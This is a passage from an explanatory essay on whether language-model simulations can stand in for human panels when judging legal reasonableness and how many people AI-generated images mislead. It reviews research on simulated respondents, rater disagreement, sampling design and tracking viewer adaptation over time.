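| Precaution common instead of rare | 5.0 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Precaution cheap instead of costly | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

With personas, six of the seven models gave more weight to custom than to cost, as people did. But the effect of custom was about twice as large as in people, and the effect of cost was four times as large. The effect of cost in people was small enough to be due to chance, so the models may reflect a real effect that Jaeger's sample was too small to confirm. They may also reflect the textbooks' emphasis on cost.

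The second experiment, by the law professor Roseanna Sommers, is about a customer who buys something only for the reward points and plans to give the item to charity. In one version the sales clerk lies about what the item is, and in the other the clerk lies about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, but they also thought he had consented more fully to that purchase. Seven of eight models matched people on how much the lies mattered, and seven matched them on consent. This is fairly impressive, since this combination of judgments is odd and runs against legal doctrine.

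After the lie about points, people rated the customer's consent at an average of 4.72 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.42 for the models. These ratings fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, so a court that used the simulation to find out whether ordinary people think the customer consented would have got the wrong answer, even though Arbel counts the simulation as a successful replication.

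In the third experiment, a consumer hears that a service has no fee, then finds a $2.99 charge on every payment, authorised in the fine print. All eight models rated the fee highest on enforceability, then consent, then fairness. Lay people and legally trained people both gave the same order, so it doesn't indicate which group's views the models reflect. Arbel therefore compared the sizes of the ratings. Five of the eight models were closer to lay people than to the legally trained group, which could easily happen by chance. Adding personas moved six of the eight closer to lay people.

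Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying "what tends to matter" than at estimating how much it matters. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a much larger test that is consistent with this. GPT-4 simulated Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments, and the simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. That is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the simulated effects were the right size, because a correlation can be 1 even if every simulated effect is twice the real one.

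Knowing the direction of an effect is enough for some decisions. Arbel imagines a regulator testing whether the words "made from natural fruit" mislead people about a juice with artificial flavours. Some simulated shoppers would see only the front label, and others would also see the ingredients. If Arbel's findings carry over, the comparison could show that the front label is more misleading on its own than with the ingredients. It couldn't show whether the label misleads the "significant minority" that the FTC requires, because that depends on the size of the effect.

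### Twenty-six models and five hundred people

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared models with people more directly by asking both for numbers. Their 25 questions included Tobia's original thirteen and covered matters such as how many days' delay or how large a fee is reasonable. They recruited 500 people online and asked about half for reasonable amounts and the rest for ideal ones. They asked 26 models the "reasonable" questions, 20 times each, without giving them personas.

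The models' answers had a significantly different distribution from people's on 23 of the 25 questions. The spread differed on 20, usually because the models' answers were closer together. On some questions, the models' median answer was also far from people's.

| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
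| Police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues think that the models broadly track human judgments, and that no model median is wildly different from people's. The second claim is hard to accept for immigrant detention, where the models' figure is nine times as high as people's. The researchers also suggest that models may favour governments and companies, though they didn't design the questions to test this.

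Recall of legal rules may explain some of the gap. American immigration law normally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home, the models nearly always answered 24 hours, which California law presumes to be reasonable. Patel and colleagues observe that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Their prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked for "legally reasonable" quantities and never told the models to predict what other people would say. Such answers are less likely to distort Arbel's comparison of two versions of a scenario.

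The models' answers were also slightly more like those of white, male, older and more educated people. On a similarity measure where 1 means an identical pattern across the 25 questions, the models scored 0.706 with people who had a bachelor's degree and 0.687 with those who didn't. The gap between men and women was smaller, at 0.702 and 0.695. All these gaps were statistically significant, but the researchers tested them on thousands of random pairings of model and human answers, which can make a very small gap significant even when the sample of people is small. Only about 65 of the people who were asked what amounts were reasonable weren't white, so the pattern is worth checking with a larger sample.

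### When the minority disappears

Lost variety matters a great deal when a standard depends on what share of people an output misleads, but it need not matter if a court wants only the typical answer.

Suppose 30% of residents would mistake the councillor's picture for a photograph. If a model always gives the majority answer, a thousand simulated residents will all call the picture fake, and the evaluator will report that it fools nobody. If 60% of residents would be fooled, the simulated rate will be 100%. Adding a control condition doesn't help. If 10% of residents would make the same mistake about the control picture, the true net rate in the 30% case is 20 percentage points, but the simulated one is zero.

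Giving a model many different personas does not necessarily solve this. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built a simulated respondent from the characteristics of each of 14,000 people who had taken part in a European survey, then compared the simulated and real answers to 15 questions about attitudes. These characteristics accounted for 19% of the variation in the real answers, compared with 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The simulated respondents tended to give the answer typical of their profile, whereas real people with the same profile disagree with one another.

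Running each persona again restored little of this disagreement. It added only 12% as much variation as the characteristics had left unexplained in people's answers. Better prompts may not fix this either. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that changes that help a simulation match individuals can worsen its match to the overall distribution.

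In the councillor's case, personas could therefore exaggerate differences between groups while hiding those within them. Suppose the picture would fool 60% of older residents and 25% of younger ones, and the town has six younger residents for every older one. The true share fooled is again 30%. A simulation that gives each group's majority answer would show every older resident fooled and no younger ones, which is 14% of all residents.

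Some of the variety is lost because of how researchers ask the questions. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave unrealistic distributions when asked directly for a rating. The researchers instead had each model write a reply in its own words, then compared it with sample statements for each point on the scale. This gave a realistic spread of ratings across 57 surveys about personal care products. It is unclear whether the method would work for beliefs about a picture. A vague reply can resemble several of the sample statements, which produces a spread that doesn't reflect real disagreement.

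### Asking a model for the share

A more direct solution is to stop simulating individuals and ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models this way on 961 questions from older surveys and 250 from polls conducted after the models' training. They expressed accuracy as a number of real people. A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people:

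r = V / G

where V is the average variance of one person's answer and G is the model's average squared error. Models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents on the older surveys and between 7 and 49 on the new polls.

If 30% of residents would believe the councillor's picture, a random sample of 23 would typically miss that figure by √(0.3 × 0.7 / 23), or about 10 percentage points. An estimate that rough is still much better than reporting zero. But r is an average over many questions, and on the older surveys, half of the best model's squared error came from its worst tenth of questions. A model can also make the same mistake on a question however many times it is asked, whereas a panel's sampling error shrinks as more people join.

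A model's estimate is more useful in combination with real answers. Bang and colleagues treat it as r extra respondents:

combined estimate = (n × panel's share + r × model's share) / (n + r).

Suppose that 50 residents see the councillor's picture and 36% call it a photograph, while a model worth 20 respondents predicts 20%. The combined estimate is (50 × 36 + 20 × 20) / 70, or about 31%. However, r is hard to know. Bang and colleagues estimated it mostly from opinion polls, and a model that predicts views on taxes quite well may predict poorly who believes a fake picture. An evaluator would have to estimate r from earlier panels that judged similar pictures.

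Using more models adds very little. All sixteen together were worth about 25 respondents on the older surveys, compared with 23 for the best one alone, because they made largely the same errors. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. This weakens one of Arbel's arguments, which relies on a calculation that seven of eight models would match the human pattern by chance only 3.5% of the time. That calculation treats the models as independent.

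### Simulating what people see

Arbel's scenarios and those of Patel and colleagues were all in writing, as were the experiments that the models had to match. None of them included pictures or voices. Predicting whether people think a fee is fair is a different task from predicting whether they will notice something odd about a face.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of the second task. A group of 1,667 adults had judged whether portraits were real or AI-made. People in their twenties were right 88.5% of the time and people in their sixties 65.9%. The researchers then gave four models 60 of the portraits and told them to answer as a typical participant in their twenties or sixties. The personas changed each model's accuracy by no more than 3.8 percentage points. GPT-5.5 did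 slightly better as someone in their sixties (90.0%) than as someone in their twenties (87.5%).

The test was only a pilot with a very simple prompt, and it used still portraits, so it doesn't cover video or speech. But the failure makes sense, because to imitate an older viewer, a model would have to ignore flaws it can detect and predict which ones that viewer would miss. The model might do better if asked what percentage of people in their sixties would be fooled, which Kim and colleagues didn't try.

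Models may still be able to rank pictures by how convincing they are. ChatGPT's portraits were harder to identify as fake than those from Google's Imagen 3, both for people and for 15 of the 19 models in the main part of the study. This resembles Arbel's result, since the models' order matched people's even though their error rates were often very different.

Work on optical illusions suggests another reason for caution. Researchers have tested models with pictures that resemble well-known illusions but don't produce the effect. A model that associates the picture with the usual description of the illusion could report an effect that no viewer would experience. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025) concludes that models increasingly match people's judgments of illusions but remain prone to biases from language. Similarly, a model might predict that viewers will notice a sixth finger because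 many articles advise counting fingers, even though most people scrolling past never look at the hands.

### The case for using simulations anyway

Most defenders of simulation don't propose replacing people. Arbel wants judges to use models as they use dictionaries, as a reference they can depart from if they explain why. Thomson Reuters' *Synthetic Surveys as Early Stage Analytical Tools for Survey Work in Litigation* (2026) suggests using simulation at the start of a project, if further research supports the method's reliability. Suchecki and Florès are much more sceptical about simulated individuals, but they also accept using simulation to pretest questionnaires.

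Pretesting seems the safest use because real respondents come afterwards. A few dozen simulated respondents, asked to explain their answers, might have revealed in an afternoon that the question about "what actually happened" in the first Carter experiment was ambiguous. If they had raised a false alarm, the researchers would have lost very little. The evaluator should vary the order of the answer options, since *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that models' survey answers depend strongly on order and labelling.

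Simulations are also attractive when the alternative is no evidence. When the FTC reviewed its rules on "Made in the USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a survey that was about 25 years old. A simulation could have indicated whether a new survey was worth paying for. A tenant who can't afford a mock jury might use a simulation to get a rough idea of how strangers would see a dispute with a landlord.

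If many simulated viewers take a commercial seriously, a judge considering whether to keep a case from a jury has a reason to doubt that reasonable people could only see the commercial as a joke, and can let a jury decide. If none of them do, the judge learns much less, because the simulation could have left out a real minority who would take it seriously. A judge who already thinks the commercial is obviously a joke may still find that result very reassuring.

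Lawyers could also try hundreds of prompts and show the court only the result that best helps their case. Arbel would require them to disclose the model, prompt and personas, and would let the other side propose alternatives. This safeguard works better for simulations than for ordinary surveys, because the opposing lawyers can rerun a simulation for a few dollars if the developer still offers the same model. They could also test the simulation on a question that a human panel has already answered, provided the model hasn't seen that answer.

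## How results change with the audience, the setting and time

Results from simulated respondents tend to hide differences between people, and results from a real panel can hide them too if the evaluator reports only the average. A picture that fools few people overall may fool most of one age group. It may also fool more people on a phone than on a laptop, or fewer people two years after someone posts it.

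### Age, sex and skill with faces

The portrait test that Kim and colleagues gave to AI models came from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), which tested 1,664 adults aged 20 to 69 online between August 2025 and January 2026. Each person judged 20 portraits one at a time, half of them real and half made with ChatGPT or Imagen 3. People were right 85.2% of the time on average, but accuracy fell steeply with age. The table uses Kim and colleagues' later recalculation, which includes three more people.

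| Age | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20s | 764 | 88.5% |
| 30s | 534 | 87.7% |
| 40s | 169 | 80.5% |
| 50s | 121 | 71.8% |
| 60s | 79 | 65.9% |

Older participants were worse at telling AI portraits from genuine photographs, not simply more trusting. Sensitivity (d') fell from 2.33 among people in their twenties to 0.87 among those in their sixties, but response bias stayed close to zero at every age. People in their sixties must therefore have accepted about a third of the AI portraits and rejected about a third of the genuine photographs. An evaluator who showed them only AI portraits would not detect their errors on genuine photographs.

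Among phone users, women did 7.7 percentage points worse than men in their fifties and 16.0 points worse in their sixties. Kim and Kim found no such gap among computer users, but few of those were older. Only 79 people across both devices were in their sixties, so the gap needs confirming. The sample is also self-selected, since people found the test through social media and online communities. Older people who take an online quiz about AI are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age, so the decline with age could be steeper in the general population. The analysis included nobody over 69, so an evaluator can't use it to predict how people over 75 would see the councillor's picture.

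Kim and Kim found that participants who felt confident about spotting AI images did better, with a correlation of 0.41 on phones and 0.27 on computers. However, they asked about confidence after the test, so finding the portraits difficult may have lowered people's confidence. The link can also reverse when the faces are harder. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues found that the people who made the most errors were the most confident. Giving confident panel members more weight would therefore be risky.

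Skill at recognising faces helps people only a little in spotting AI-generated ones. Researchers at UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University tested 36 super-recognisers, people with exceptional memory for faces, and 89 others on 200 faces. Their paper, "Too good to be true", appeared in the British Journal of Psychology. Dolan (2026) reports in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* that super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the others 50.7%. The AI faces had unusually average proportions, and super-recognisers seemed to use this as a clue. The two groups' scores overlapped considerably, and Gilbert (2026) reports in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* that some of the ordinary participants beat super-recognisers.

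The researchers also simulated pooling eight people's answers, which made super-recognisers considerably more accurate but didn't help the others. This is expected, because if eight people are each right 57.3% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 66% of the time (splitting ties at random), whereas the majority of eight people who are guessing is right only 50% of the time. Pooling can help a platform identify AI-made faces, but it is unsuitable for measuring deception, because people usually see a post alone and a group's majority can be right while many of its members are fooled.

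The choice of pictures affected accuracy more than the choice of people. Ordinary participants scored 50.7% in one experiment and 85.2% in the other, a larger gap than that between people in their twenties and sixties. The age gap also depends on the generator. Among Kim and Kim's phone users, accuracy fell by 0.76 points per year of age for ChatGPT's portraits and 0.48 for Imagen's. An evaluator therefore can't apply an age correction from this study to the councillor's picture.

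### Four ways to combine the answers

Suppose 1,000 residents see the councillor's picture and rate how likely it is to be a genuine photograph, from 0 to 100. The evaluator counts anyone who answers above 50 as misled. All the numbers are invented.

| Age | People | Misled |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 450 | 90 (20%) |
| 45 to 74 | 500 | 200 (40%) |
| 75 and over | 50 | 32 (64%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 322 (32%) |

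The misled residents rate the picture 90 on average and the rest rate it 15, so the overall mean is 39. Whether a rule against realistic fakes covers the picture depends on how the rule combines these ratings.

| The rule covers a picture if | Result | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| The mean rating is above 50 | 39 | No |
| A majority is misled | 32% | No |
| At least 25% are misled | 32% | Yes |
| Most of any one age group is misled | 64% of over-75s | Yes |

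The mean is the hardest of these to interpret because it depends on both how many people believe the picture and how sure they are. If the residents who weren't misled had answered 35 on average instead of 15, the mean would have been 53 and the rule would have covered the picture, even though no more residents were misled.

A majority rule is a natural reading of laws about an average or reasonable person, but it leaves out 322 people who think they have seen a real photograph. The share of people misled is the best measure for the councillor's case because the damage to his reputation grows with each person who believes the picture. This measure still needs a threshold and a control group.

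Using the result from the most easily misled group comes closest to the EU's approach to vulnerable audiences. It protects people whose results an average would hide, but it becomes very strict when there are many small groups. If the true rate is 40% in each of ten groups and the panel includes 50 people from each, there is about a 45% chance that at least one group's result will be above 50%.

An evaluator can avoid choosing a rule by publishing each group's rate and its share of the audience. A court or platform can then apply its own rule, or work out the result for a different audience. With these numbers, over-75s would have to make up about 58% of the viewers before a majority was misled.

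### What research on raters shows about majorities

AI developers often ask three to five people to label each output and keep the majority's answer. If five randomly chosen residents judged the councillor's picture, there would be a 77% chance that none was over 75. A majority of the five would call the picture genuine about 19% of the time, so the verdict would depend partly on luck. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that a two-to-one split among three raters could also arise because one misread the post.

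*DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a larger collection of ratings for studying disagreement among raters, with more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. According to *GRASP* (2023), 123 Americans, spread about equally over 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, rated the same 350 conversations for one part of the dataset. Their disagreement remained high, which suggests that much of it isn't noise that a bigger panel would remove.

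In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 raters, in 30 groups of nearly equal size, judge harm in AI-generated images. Agreement among raters was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers favoured images that had already divided trained raters. In simulated panels of five, the Black, Latinx and South Asian groups each flagged 24 to 28 images for bias that would have passed on everyone else's ratings. Still, a rater's group was a weak predictor of their individual scores. A Black rater would give a higher harm score than a White rater 57% of the time, when 50% would mean no difference.

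These raters were judging harm, so a dissenting minority might have been right. The minority who mistake the councillor's picture for a photograph are wrong, but the rule is meant to prevent that mistake, so the case against majority voting is stronger here.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that lets users choose explicitly whose judgments a classifier follows. The program learns to predict how each rater would label a new item. The user specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, and the program repeatedly draws raters who fit, predicts their labels and combines them. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries for judging toxic comments, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. An evaluator could in principle choose a jury of the councillor's neighbours, but only if some of those neighbours had rated pictures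 for the training data.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied how many raters it takes to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. On the 350 DICES conversations, most measures needed 40 to 100 raters per item. For a set of toxic comments, one rater per item was sometimes enough, so no single number suits every dataset. They also found that researchers overstate their certainty if they ignore that the same people rate many items. For example, 50 residents of a town who each judge 20 pictures give 1,000 answers, but those answers carry less information about the town than one answer each from 1,000 residents.

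Removing unreliable raters can also change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people who answered inconsistently gave lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). Excluding them would make the same content look more harmful.

### The cost of measuring a small group

The 95% margin of error for a percentage near 50% is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n).

The margin of error can be as large as 3 percentage points for a panel of 1,000, and 14 for the 50 people over 75. The margin for their 64% is 13 points, so the true figure could be from about 51% to 77%. This is only just enough to say that the picture misleads most people over 75.

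Cutting the margin for over-75s to 5 points takes about 384 of them. If they are 5% of the town, a simple random sample would need around 7,700 residents. It is much cheaper to recruit extra older people deliberately, then weight each group by its share of the population. With 400 people from each age group and the same rates as before, the overall estimate is

0.45 × 20% + 0.50 × 40% + 0.05 × 64% ≈ 32%.

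This design uses 1,200 people and has a margin of error of about 3 points for the whole town and 5 for over-75s. The 200 additional participants make the result for over-75s far more useful. Without the weights, the estimate for the town would be 41%, which is too high because over-75s would count for a third of the estimate.

### Screens, scrolling, accounts and captions

In Kim and Kim's study, people using computers were 3.7 points more accurate than people using phones. Accuracy fell with age by 0.23 points per year on computers and 0.61 on phones, or about 9 and 24 points over forty years. Participants chose their own devices, so these gaps may partly reflect differences between the people who use each device. Randomly assigning devices would show how much the device itself matters.

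Many experiments exclude phones. Kramer and colleagues did so to make sure people saw the faces at a reasonable size. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), Gray, Davis and colleagues also told people to use a desktop or laptop. Excluding phones reduces noise, but it probably makes viewers look better at spotting fakes than they are in daily life.

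Participants also look for longer than many people would in a feed. Players of Pavão's web game took 7.3 seconds per picture on average, and Kim and Kim set no time limit. An evaluator could randomly assign people to see the councillor's picture for one second, three seconds or as long as they like.

The account that posts a picture may matter as much as the picture. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) tested a mock social media feed that shows how a creator used AI and how openly the account has disclosed AI use before. Fifteen viewers each assessed nine posts about the US-Iran conflict. They used the account's history to judge whether it was trustworthy, but approving of a disclosure didn't consistently make them trust what the picture showed. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest asking viewers about the account and the picture separately.

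Labels are also part of the setting, and platforms apply them unreliably. LeeYouk cites an audit of four large platforms, which labelled only 33% of the deepfakes experts had identified in a sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a label would cut the share of people misled by the councillor's picture from 32% to 15%. If the platform labels a third of such pictures, the expected share is about 26%, so an evaluator who tested only the labelled version would underestimate how many people are misled.

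An evaluator can vary several features of the setting in one experiment. Two captions, two accounts and two screen sizes make eight combinations, each shown to 125 of the 1,000 residents. Every resident contributes to all three comparisons. To estimate the effect of the caption, for instance, the evaluator compares the 500 people who saw one caption with the 500 who saw the other, with a margin of error of about 6 points. It is harder to tell whether the caption matters more on phones, because the margin of error for that difference is about 12 points.

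### Better fakes, new cues and doubts about real pictures

Fakes tend to become harder to spot as image generators improve, but not steadily. Tan and colleagues cite a study in which detection rates fell substantially for images from more advanced models. However, Gray and colleagues say that the UNSW and ANU experiment used StyleGAN2, an older program that specialises in faces. Its faces were much harder to detect than the ChatGPT portraits in Kim and Kim's study, though the UNSW and ANU researchers had also screened out images with obvious flaws.

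Miller and colleagues found that people judged White AI faces human more often than real White faces. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports the reverse for faces made with diffusion models, a newer type of generator. Its faces were also more diverse, so the generator may not be the only reason for the difference.

Viewers also change as they learn what to look for. Gray and colleagues gave some participants five minutes of training, which included examples of flaws, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth, and ten practice faces with feedback. Super-recognisers caught 41% of the fakes without training and 64% with it, while people recruited through Prolific caught 31% and 51%, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025). The trained and untrained participants were different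 people, but the gain is large enough to be convincing.

Lessons in spotting fake faces can go out of date. Once generators draw teeth correctly, a viewer who checks the teeth will accept the fakes and may reject a real person with an unusual smile. James Dunn, who led the UNSW and ANU research, recommends "a healthy level of scepticism". That makes sense for someone deciding whether to send money to a stranger, but people who can't tell real faces from fake ones will reject both equally if they become more sceptical.

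People already often mistake real pictures for AI-made ones. Participants called about 14% of the real portraits AI-made in Kim and Kim's study, about 20% of the real pictures in Li and colleagues' experiment, and 36% in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Such doubt helps people caught doing wrong dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. LeeYouk suggests that dramatic AI images of war lead people to expect more spectacular suffering, so that authentic pictures seem unconvincing. This is plausible, but the feed experiment didn't test it.

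Most rules about deception count only the people who believe a fake, so an evaluator who follows them will miss the harm done when people disbelieve a genuine picture. To measure that harm, the evaluator could use a genuine photograph of a councillor taking a bribe and a fake one of the same kind. Half of each audience would also read the councillor's claim that the picture is AI-made. If the claim reduced belief in both pictures by 30 points, it would protect a guilty councillor as well as an innocent one.

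### Repeating the panel with fixed pictures

A single panel can't show whether viewers are adapting, as Kim and Kim acknowledge about their own results. Comparing two panels from different years can't show it either if the items also changed, as they did between Müller and Choong's two listening games.

The solution is to include some of the same pictures, called anchor items, in every round. Each time, a new sample of people judges the anchors together with pictures from current generators. Because the anchors stay the same, any change in their results between rounds comes from the viewers. Within a round, the same people judge the anchors and the new pictures, so any difference in the results comes from the pictures.

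| Panel and pictures | Fakes called fake | Real pictures called fake | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, anchors | 70% | 15% | 1.56 | 0.26 |
| 2028, anchors | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| 2028, new pictures | 55% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.27 |

Viewers caught 10 percentage points more of the anchor fakes in 2028 because they had become more suspicious, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell real from fake, hardly changed. They caught 25 points fewer of the new fakes than of the anchors because the generators had improved. Someone who had only the first and last rows would see sensitivity fall and bias stay the same, and would miss the growing suspicion. This is because the bias measure, c, is relative to the midpoint between real and fake pictures, which moves when the fakes become more realistic.

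Kim and colleagues used a fixed set of portraits in this way to compare AI models. The best model released by June 2026 scored 87.1%, and one released in July scored 92.8%. The portraits were the same, so the improvement must come from the models. But the portraits had been online since August 2025, along with public data showing which were fake, so newer models may have seen the answers during training. Human viewers could also come across published anchors, so an evaluator should keep anchors private and replace only a few in each round, so that successive rounds still overlap. Each panel also needs the same mix of ages and devices, or a change in who took part will look like a change in how viewers respond.

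Anchors would also help in a lawsuit heard long after the harm. If the councillor sues in 2028 over a picture posted in 2026, a new panel will judge how convincing it is to viewers in 2028. In the invented example, fakes that fooled 30% of people in 2026 fooled only 20% two years later. An expert with results for similar anchors from both years could estimate how many more of the councillor's neighbours would have believed the picture when it first appeared.
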